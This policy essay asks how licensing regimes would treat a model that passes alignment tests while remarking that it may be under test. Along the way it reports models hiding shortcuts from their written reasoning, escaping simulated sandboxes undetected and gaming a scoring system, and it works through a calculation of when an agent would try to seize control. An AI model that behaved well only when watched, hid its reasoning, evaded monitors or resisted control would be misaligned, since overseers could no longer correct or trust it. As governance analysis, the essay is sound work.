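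A calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that an authority starts with a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and that the model then passes every test. Let *r* be the probability that a misaligned model recognises the whole test suite and behaves well throughout. The calculation makes two further assumptions:

- An aligned model always passes.
- A misaligned model that does not recognise the suite misbehaves at least once, and the testers notice.

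Under these assumptions a misaligned model passes with probability *r*, so Bayes' rule gives:

Chance of misalignment after a clean pass = 0.2*r* / (0.2*r* + 0.8)

| Chance that a misaligned model recognises the suite (*r*) | Chance of misalignment after a clean pass |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 0.96 | 19% |

A clean pass nearly halves the estimated risk if *r* is 0.5, but barely lowers it if *r* is 0.96. Lowering the estimate to Greenblatt's limit of 0.25% would require an *r* of about 0.01.

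The second assumption is optimistic about the tests. If a misaligned model that failed to recognise the test suite still behaved well half the time, a clean pass with *r* at 0.5 would leave a 16% chance of misalignment instead of 11%.

Nobody has measured *r* for any advanced model. The AI Security Institute's 96% is the share of cases in one evaluation in which one model considered that it might be in a test. This differs from *r* because considering the possibility is weaker than recognising a test, and because *r* describes only misaligned models, while the institute did not know whether this model was misaligned. The figure also does not measure whether the model behaved differently as a result.

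The value of *r* also depends on how correlated the tests are. If a misaligned model had a 96% chance of recognising each of 100 tests, independently of the others, it would recognise all 100 only 1.7% of the time. A clean pass would then lower the 20% to about 0.4%. An authority therefore has good reason to use many different tests, written by people who do not share methods.

Real tests are unlikely to be that independent, because a model can look for the same signs of an artificial scenario in every test, such as a conveniently placed password. A misaligned model could also behave well whenever a test seemed possible, and misbehave only in a situation that no tester could plausibly have staged.

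### Written reasoning as evidence

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Reading it might let an authority distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves well only because it is being observed. Developers already rely on this reasoning. OpenAI has used it as part of how it monitors its models, and the company's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes the ability to monitor models as a core pillar of its safety cases.

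A model's written reasoning is useful only while the model writes down what matters. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so someone who read only the reasoning might have thought that the training had worked. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

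In light of the accident, a licensing authority could require a developer to disclose whether any part of training had rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, and could discount that reasoning as evidence if it had. The authority would need access to the training records as well as the finished model, because clean reasoning looks the same whether or not training shaped it in this way.

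Even without such an accident, the reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the AI Security Institute's 96% figure, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

One property is how much a model can work out without writing anything down. The institute measured this with mathematics problems, rating their difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best earlier model had managed problems of about six minutes. The institute also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than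 older ones but still struggled to keep the content out over tens of thousands of words.

In another experiment, researchers asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, while earlier models had all stayed below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

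Because the researchers asked the model to escape, the experiment measures its ability to do so and does not show that it wanted to. In a licence application, the result would count against a control argument that relied on a similar monitor. The many refusals are mildly reassuring about whether the model wanted to escape, though a model that recognised the test might refuse for that reason alone.

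OpenAI expects written reasoning to become weaker evidence as models grow more intelligent. Its researchers studied this indirectly by measuring how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Larger-scale training tends to improve reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on data generated by other models can increase control over what is written. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. For now, an admission of bad intent in a model's reasoning is strong evidence that the model is misaligned, but the absence of one is weaker evidence that it is aligned than it was a year ago.

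### Whether good training carries over

A licensing authority could instead examine how the developer trained the model. This would help if researchers knew which training methods produce good behaviour in situations the training did not cover.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested several training methods on older Claude models. They trained one model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, and its rate of misbehaviour fell to about zero in fictional dilemmas where the model itself could misbehave. Giving advice is quite different from behaving well in a dilemma, so the training seems to have taught something more general than a list of correct answers. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

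In one experiment, training a model directly on cases that resembled the test improved its score on the test but not its behaviour in separate audits. A developer that knew what an authority's examination contained could likewise get a good score without making the model safer, even if it did not mean to cheat. The authority would therefore need tests that the developer had never seen, and would have to replace them whenever they leaked into training data.

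Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training failed to generalize. They identified methods that did better on older models, while Lindsey was describing the usual result.

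An authority could reasonably prefer an applicant that had used the better training methods, but it could not infer from the training alone that a new model was safe. The evidence that the training carried over came from further tests, which a newer model might recognise as tests more often than the older models did.

### A developer's own case against sabotage

Anthropic has come closest to writing the document that a licensing authority would receive. Its reports assess whether a model might use its position inside an organisation to sabotage safety research, plant hidden flaws in code or influence important decisions. Over successive reports, Anthropic has moved away from arguing that the model is unable to do these things.

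In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's models of summer 2025 to be very low but not completely negligible. Two of the three key claims about Claude Opus 4 in the full report (Anthropic, 2025) were that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks and that it was bad at deception when the task was complex. Both claims rely on the model's lack of ability, and Anthropic said it was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's full abilities. In February 2026, the company gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same risk rating.

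By August 2026 the models were considerably stronger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model of similar ability, and its case against sabotage has eight claims. The last two are that the company has thought of the important dangers and that nobody has deliberately built in misalignment. The other six draw on three of the kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues distinguished:

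| Claim, in brief | Main kind of argument |
|---|---|
| The models probably cannot do much in secret | Inability |
| The misalignment already observed is unlikely to do great harm | Trustworthiness |
| Severe hidden misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely | Trustworthiness |
| Hidden misalignment that appears only in some situations is unlikely to do great harm | Trustworthiness and inability |
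| The company would probably prevent a catastrophe from observed or occasional misalignment | Control |
| It would be somewhat likely to prevent one from hidden misalignment of the widespread kind | Control |

The case depends on the models' inability more than the number of separate claims suggests, because several of the other claims assume it. Anthropic treats having found no severe hidden misalignment as evidence that there is none, but it is evidence only if the models could not have hidden it. The control claims are that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that monitors would cover many of them, and that somebody would notice at least one. This argument also fails if the model can act in secret.

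Some of the evidence does not depend on misalignment being hard to hide. Anthropic examined the training process for anything likely to produce widespread misalignment, and drew on experiments in which researchers had deliberately trained models to be misaligned. But it judged that these two sources of evidence made widespread misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Without the claim that misalignment is hard to hide, the case would support a much weaker conclusion.

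Anthropic acknowledges this weakness. The first limitation it lists is that models may be able to do more in secret than it believes, and another is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The AI Security Institute's December results, which cover newer models than the August report does, are relevant to both. They suggest that Anthropic's claim about what models can do in secret will be harder to defend each time the company has to make it.

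In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the cyber incidents had made it less certain. It kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2. Neither rating corresponds to a published number, so an authority could not compare it with a limit such as 0.25%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the latest rating, but complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel.

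Outside reviewers have also relied on limits on what the models can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, reviewed the 2025 pilot and later the August report. It said the August report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That criticism also matters for the sabotage case, which rests partly on the models not yet being able to carry out a complicated plot.

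METR's tests of new models show how hard it has become to establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. In June 2026 it tried to find one quickly for Mythos 5 by giving the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, but the model did too well for the tasks to establish a limit. METR (2026) still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic. In November METR (2026) judged it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

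The terms of the November review would probably not satisfy a licensing authority. METR received no payment, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Under a rule Anthropic adopted in April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request outside reviews of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers. An authority with legal powers could choose the reviewers itself and give them access the company would rather refuse.

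### The case for combining the evidence

The best argument for taking all this evidence seriously is that models still fail the tests. Mythos 5 left its sandbox in 39% of scenarios and attacked real targets in nine of 43 runs, even though it often believed that it was in a simulation. If models already hid their faults reliably, tests would not keep finding them. A model that does much better has at least passed tests that a recent, very capable model failed.

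The argument is stronger when the evidence comes from different sources. For Mythos 5, Anthropic drew on reports from early users, a review of the training data, automated audits, measurements of the model's internal activity and tests by outside groups. To escape all of these checks, a misaligned model would have to recognise the tests, keep its plans out of its written reasoning, avoid leaving signs of them in its internal activity and behave well through months of ordinary use.

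Suppose, as in the worked example, that the authority starts with a 20% probability that the model is misaligned, and that a misaligned model would pass the behavioural tests 96% of the time. Suppose the authority also has three independent sources of evidence, each of which would expose four misaligned models in five. A misaligned model would then pass everything with a probability of 0.96 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.8%. If the model passed, the probability that it was misaligned would fall to about 0.19%, which is below even Greenblatt's limit, although each of the three sources would miss one misaligned model in five.

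The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review. It concludes that existing oversight methods largely work well for today's systems, but that the properties those methods depend on are likely to erode. The experts disagreed about whether honeypot tests provide meaningful evidence at all.

The calculation assumes that the sources of evidence are independent, and they may not be. The ability to tell when it is being watched could help a model pass behavioural tests, write harmless reasoning and behave well wherever its developer monitors it. If that ability makes every source of evidence useless except the study of the model's internals, a clean record lowers the 20% only to about 4.6%, compared with 0.19% if the sources are independent.

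Researchers can partly measure how much the methods' failures overlap by deliberately training misaligned models, giving them to auditors who do not know which models are misaligned, and counting how many get past each method and how many get past all of them. A licensing authority could require such a trial before accepting a developer's methods. The results would apply most directly to the kinds of misalignment that researchers know how to create. Anthropic has found its deliberately misaligned models fairly easy to detect, but a model that became misaligned by accident and was capable enough to hide it might be harder to catch.

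## Proposals that would make developers prove a model safe

Some proposals, such as the FRONTIER Act and draft legislation from Anthropic, would let a developer release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous. Others would put at least part of the burden of proof on the developer, but few of them specify what alignment evidence would be enough to license a model that could cause a catastrophe. The test-case model has passed every alignment test, but its outputs often mention that it may be under test. Depending on the proposal, the result could be anything from release to an outright ban.

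### Licences that depend on procedure or official judgement

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues considered licensing the release of highly capable models, and perhaps their development. The group included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Another option they considered was an authority that could punish companies for breaking safety standards. The rules would cover models that might be able to, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon or evade human control by deception. The group did not think the models then in use had reached this level.

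They proposed that a developer assess both what a model could do and how controllable it was. The assessed risk would determine the terms of release, from no restrictions to no release at all, so dangerous abilities would not automatically lead to a ban. In many cases they thought an intermediate option might be appropriate, such as release after further training to avoid risky instructions. Under this proposal, an authority could either approve or refuse the test-case model. The model's test record would count as evidence that it was controllable, but somebody would have to decide how far that made up for its dangerous abilities, and how much to discount the record because the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

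In September 2023 two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a short framework for an AI law. An independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to run programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. These conditions cover the company's practices and don't specify a test result that would rule a model out, so the developer of the test-case model could meet all of them. The oversight body could audit applicants and might decide that no adequate risk programme would allow the release of such a model, but the senators left that open.

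The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, gave far more detail in a model bill of April 2024, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would create a federal agency to issue permits for advanced AI, and it sorts systems into four levels of concern. The test-case model would belong in the highest level, "extremely high-concern", which is for systems that already have an ability that could pose a major security risk. The agency would judge applications against its own safety standards, so developers would not know what evidence of alignment might persuade it until it issued its rules.

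Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject in September 2025 with a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme suits the test-case model because the dangers it covers include loss of control and scheming, and the bill's definition of scheming includes manipulating safety evaluations.

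A developer complies by taking part and supplying what the department requests, whether or not its model passes. Even if the department's evaluators reported that they could not tell whether the test-case model was aligned, or that they thought it was scheming, the bill itself would still allow the release. The results would give the government much better evidence about dangerous models and inform a plan for permanent federal oversight, which the department would send to Congress.

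The bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so the test-case model would not qualify if its developer had used less computation. The department could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

### The case for banning what tests cannot clear

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues rejected the assumption that testing could settle whether a model is safe. They argued that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" at all. The five authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield, who had also contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation* a year earlier.

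They define a long-term planning agent as a system designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long period. Reinforcement learning can produce such an agent if the rewards depend on what happens over a long time, but a model that has only learned to predict human writing doesn't meet the definition.

Cohen and colleagues begin with an agent that tries to maximise its reward. People who control the reward can withhold it, so the agent would expect to collect more if it could take control of the reward and keep people from interfering. Until it had the chance, it would do best to appear cooperative. Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents generally have the same incentive, since people who can shut down or redirect an agent are an obstacle to almost any long-term goal it might have.

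A simple calculation shows why the length of the plan matters. Suppose that an agent earns one unit of reward each day it runs, and that people have a 0.1% chance each day of shutting it down. If it cooperates and plans over *T* days, its expected reward is

(1 − 0.999^*T*) / 0.001

If it tries to seize control, it either succeeds, with probability *s*, and collects the full *T* units, or fails and gets nothing. Its expected reward is then *sT*. Seizing control is the better plan when *s* is greater than the first amount divided by *T*:

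| Planning period | Expected reward from cooperating | Chance of success needed to make seizing control worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 29.6 | 99% |
| 1 year | 306 | 84% |
| 10 years | 974 | 27% |

An agent that plans a month ahead has almost no reason to take the risk, but one that plans ten years ahead would take it at odds of about one in four. More capable agents are more likely to have such odds.

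Cohen and colleagues then argue that any test for this would be either too dangerous to run or not very informative. If the test gives the agent a real opportunity to escape human control, a dangerous agent may take it, and the test itself would cause the disaster. If the opportunity is fake, a sufficiently capable agent may notice and behave well.

Under this proposal, governments would intervene before an agent is built, because no test result could justify a licence. Officials would list dangerous abilities and estimate the resources, such as computing power, needed to build a long-term planning agent that had them. Developers could not build long-term planning agents with resources above that limit, and governments would monitor and control those resources. Officials would set the limit low, since an estimate that was too high could let a dangerous agent through.

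The test-case model closely fits their description of the testing problem, but whether they would ban it depends on how its developer trained it. Current models first learn to predict text and then go through reinforcement learning, increasingly on long tasks, so a regulator would have to decide how much of this reinforcement learning makes a model a long-term planning agent. If the test-case model counted as one, their proposal would have barred the developer from building it, and no safety case could get the application approved.

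The argument's weak point is the calculation's assumption that training produces an agent that cares about its total future reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned rewards in the past, and the resulting model might care about something else or have no consistent long-term goal. Fable 5.2's habit of exploiting a flawed scoring system, which peralice observed, is some evidence that training can make a model pursue the score instead of the task, but that behaviour falls far short of planning to remove the people who do the scoring.

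However, Cohen and colleagues don't need to be sure that an agent would reason this way. If it might, and no safe test can rule that out, then an applicant who has to prove the agent safe has not done so. A more serious difficulty for their argument is that tests still catch misbehaviour in very capable models, as when Mythos 5 attacked real targets. Their claim is about agents more capable than that, and it may be becoming more relevant, since models increasingly identify situations as possible tests. But a regulator would still have to decide when a model is so capable that good test results no longer count as evidence of safety, and the model's test scores are a poor guide to that.

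Bengio and Russell also signed the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They would not lift the ban until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers would build superintelligence "safely and controllably".

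These conditions apply to superintelligence in general, so no company could meet them with good evidence about its own model. Scientific consensus would be hard to reach, since experts disagree even about the value of honeypot tests. Consensus would also not be enough without public support, which an alignment result cannot create. The statement would cover the test-case model only if it were superintelligent, but a model could help cause a catastrophe without being better than people at everything.

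### A ban with an exception for a good argument

The campaign group ControlAI would combine a ban with a licensing system. Its brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning national AI safety institutes into regulators. A developer would need a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the limit in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Data centres above a certain size and companies that build applications on a licensed model would also need licences, though approval would be automatic for applications that did not make the model significantly more capable.

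In addition, the regulator would prohibit four things, even in models below the licensing limits:

- AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks;
- AI without a safety case, which the brief describes as a robust argument for why the AI "won't use the capabilities of concern";
- AI that is able to escape its designated environment, or that has access to outside systems which the regulator considers unsafe, even if someone authorised that access;
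- AI that improves or develops other AI.

A developer that broke one of these prohibitions could lose its licence, have to watch the regulator delete its system, and face criminal prosecution.

Of all the licensing proposals, the rule on safety cases comes closest to addressing the test-case model directly. It assumes that a model may have dangerous capabilities and requires a trustworthiness argument, meaning an argument that the model will not use them. If no robust argument exists, nobody may develop or deploy the model. The available arguments are weak, so a strict regulator would probably have to refuse the test-case model and every model like it. However, the brief does not define "robust", so a lenient regulator could accept the clean test record as a robust argument.

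The other prohibitions would often make the safety case irrelevant. Under the rule on escape, a developer would have to show that the model cannot escape, even if it could show that the model would not try. Mythos 5.2 sometimes escaped from the AI Security Institute's weakest simulated sandbox when researchers asked it to try. A regulator could treat that as a violation, or require a stronger sandbox and test again. The rule against AI that improves other AI would also cover much of the ordinary work of today's leading companies, whose models help write the code for their successors.

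Timing is also a problem, because the brief would require a training licence before the model exists, when there are no test results to judge. To get the licence, the developer would submit plans for reducing risk and for shutting a system down if it posed unacceptable risks. A regulator could therefore approve training a model without knowing whether a safety case for it would be possible, and would face the harder decision after the company had spent the money.

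### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the most specific account of how the evidence should change as models improve. Version 3.0 of this voluntary policy took effect in February 2026, when Anthropic also withdrew its own commitment to pause. It separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry cover four levels of capability, and at each one a developer should make "a strong argument" for safety:

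| Capability | What the developer should argue | What the argument would probably rest on |
|---|---|---|
| The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Individual users and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Safeguards that are hard to get around, and precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights |
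| The model can significantly help expert-backed teams to make weapons far deadlier than the COVID-19 pandemic | The same for stronger attackers | Similar measures to a higher standard, with security at roughly RAND's level 4 |
| People rely heavily on the model and give it extensive access, so that it could plausibly carry out disastrous sabotage | The model will not carry out such sabotage | At first, mainly limits on what it can do; later, some combination of restrictions, monitoring, tests of its abilities and evidence that it lacks the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage |
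| The model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in important fields | Neither state-backed users nor company insiders could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and the model is unlikely to cause one by itself | All of these measures to a higher standard, with very careful checks for evidence that AI systems have manipulated |

Anthropic has already stopped relying on inability to argue that models at the two weapons levels are safe. A model reaches either level only if it can give significant help, so the argument depends on keeping dangerous users from getting that help. This is mostly a control argument directed at people. A developer can test it by paying experts to attack the safeguards, and the experts don't have to know the model's goals.

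The argument shifts to trustworthiness at the third level, sabotage. Anthropic expects the case to be "relatively simple" when sabotage first becomes plausible, because the developer can still rely heavily on the model's limits. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer also uses evidence about the model's propensities. The policy does not specify when a developer must stop relying on inability. It also calls for "some combination" of the measures, so a company with good monitoring and tight restrictions might need only modest evidence that its model is trustworthy.

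At the research level, a developer should argue that nobody has trained dangerous goals into the model, deliberately or by accident, or that the model is "otherwise unlikely" to cause catastrophic harm by itself. The second option lets a company rely on control if it cannot establish the model's goals. Anthropic warns that by this stage AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, and may be good enough at deception to tamper with it. A company would then need to check whether a misaligned model produced its key evidence.

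These recommendations call for an affirmative argument that the test-case model is safe. A clean test record would be part of that argument, and the model's remarks about tests would weaken it. Restrictions and monitoring inside the company could support the case for internal use, but would support a public release much less. The recommendations do not give a maximum probability of catastrophe, so two honest reviewers with the same estimate of the risk could disagree about whether the argument was strong. One might accept the 3% chance of scheming that Greenblatt thought could remain after very favourable evidence, while the other might consider it far too high.

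Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different views of good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide which of them must make a safety argument and which arguments are adequate. If national regulators do this, Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Until then, auditors and standards bodies might review the arguments under voluntary arrangements.

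The recommendations call for third parties to judge a developer's argument, but they include no standard for third parties to apply and do not specify what the developer should do if they reject the argument. Anthropic also says that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It expects to keep meeting them at the sabotage level but does not guarantee this, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It makes no such prediction for the research level.

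### Limits that rise as safeguards improve

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a series of limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, instead of a single approval. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they suggest that companies agree on these limits, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past each limit. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

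Altman and Brockman also make a point that most licensing proposals overlook, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). On this view, no trustworthiness argument would be enough. If the test-case model were above the current limit, its developer would have to hold it back until people could monitor and understand such systems, even if someone found a way to read its goals and they turned out to be good.

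Constantin points out that the proposal has no number for the first limit, nobody to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the limit. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too dismissive of the underlying idea, but the proposal as it stands would not require a company to change what it does.

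In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, wrote that the world would probably need an international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, to inspect the most powerful systems, test whether they met safety standards and restrict their release. They also suggested capping how much AI capability could grow each year. They thought then that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult, but in 2026 Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build it than lose human control.

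Any system of limits needs a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI's current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next, then

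loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. A limit would set the lowest perplexity a model could have until monitoring reached an agreed milestone.

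Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared limits and published Anthropic's figures, but saw three problems with relying on this measure.

Perplexity does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to write code and solve problems. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models on an overall capability score. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's published figures also show little difference between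 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

Companies could also raise a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, and since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot that, but a company could be subtler. If a model gave a probability of one in a trillion to some unimportant symbol that made up 1% of the test text, its perplexity would rise by about 30%, but it would be as capable as before at almost everything else.

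Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, the limit could make models less trustworthy while appearing to hold them back.

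Alongside perplexity, he would track three things: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what a regulator needs to know, but they are still measures of capability. They would help decide when a developer must produce stronger evidence of safety, but would not show whether that evidence was good enough.

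Comparing companies is difficult too. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two published curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test text. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. Once it was relaxed, a company could apply them all at once and quickly return close to its earlier path. They still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party decides whether companies comply.

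Larsen and colleagues also think a perplexity limit is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it uses a concrete number. But the limit only sets when a company stops. To start again, the company would have to show that people could understand and monitor the next model, and nobody has proposed a number for that. The AI Security Institute found that monitoring is already getting harder, so the first milestone could become harder to reach while companies wait for it.

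The table shows how each proposal would apply to the test-case model if a government or the industry adopted it as written.

| Proposal | What would happen to the test-case model | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Official discretion: release, restricted release or refusal, depending on the assessed risk | A regulator, if there is a licensing system |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Nothing stated: the company must run safety programmes, with no required result | An independent oversight body |
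| Center for AI Policy's model bill, 2024 | Official discretion: a permit decision at the highest level of concern | A new federal agency, under its own rules |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2024 | Ban, if it counts as a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent | Officials who set the line before anyone builds the model |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Release allowed once the developer takes part in testing, whatever the results | Nobody: the Department of Energy tests but cannot refuse |
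| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Ban if it is superintelligent; otherwise nothing stated | Scientific consensus and the public |
| ControlAI | Ban, unless there is a robust argument that it will not use its dangerous abilities and it breaks no other prohibition | A national AI regulator |
| Anthropic's industry recommendations, 2026 | Affirmative argument: a "strong argument" that may combine control with evidence of propensity | Third parties, not yet chosen |
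| Altman and Brockman, 2026 | Held back if it is above the current limit, until safeguards are sufficient | Not stated |

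## Bills and laws that allow release unless danger is shown

Nobody can prove that the test-case model is aligned or that it is misaligned. A strict licensing authority would have to refuse it, but under most of the rules that American legislators have passed or negotiated, its developer could release it, and the government could intervene only if it could point to a danger.

The most detailed of these rules is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four other sponsors, two from each party. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, but the July text is still a good test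 of how such a rule would work.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require of a developer

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and larger companies have more duties. A developer is "large" if it has had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and "very large" if it has had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

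The bill is concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- the model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
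- the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must file a disclosure statement each year and pay a fee to develop or operate a frontier model. The statement contains only the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement is what Guha and colleagues call registration rather than licensing.

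A large developer would also have to publish a framework that explains how it assesses dangerous capabilities and decides whether to release a model. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. The bill does not require any particular evidence of alignment, but the Under Secretary could perhaps add such a requirement.

The framework is binding once the company publishes it, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. If the developer of the test-case model had promised never to release a dangerous model without a robust argument that it is trustworthy, releasing this one could be illegal. If the developer had promised only to run its tests and review the results, it could release the model. A company can also change its framework if it publishes a justification within 30 days.

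The developer must publish its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a model, and it must not knowingly convey a false impression of them. Publishing the test-case model's perfect scores without its remarks about being tested might break this rule. If the developer published both, it would comply and could legally release the model.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

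Each very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess whether it was achieving "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

If *B* is the expected benefit, *L* is the loss from a catastrophe and *p* is its probability, one simple way to apply the definition is to accept the model when

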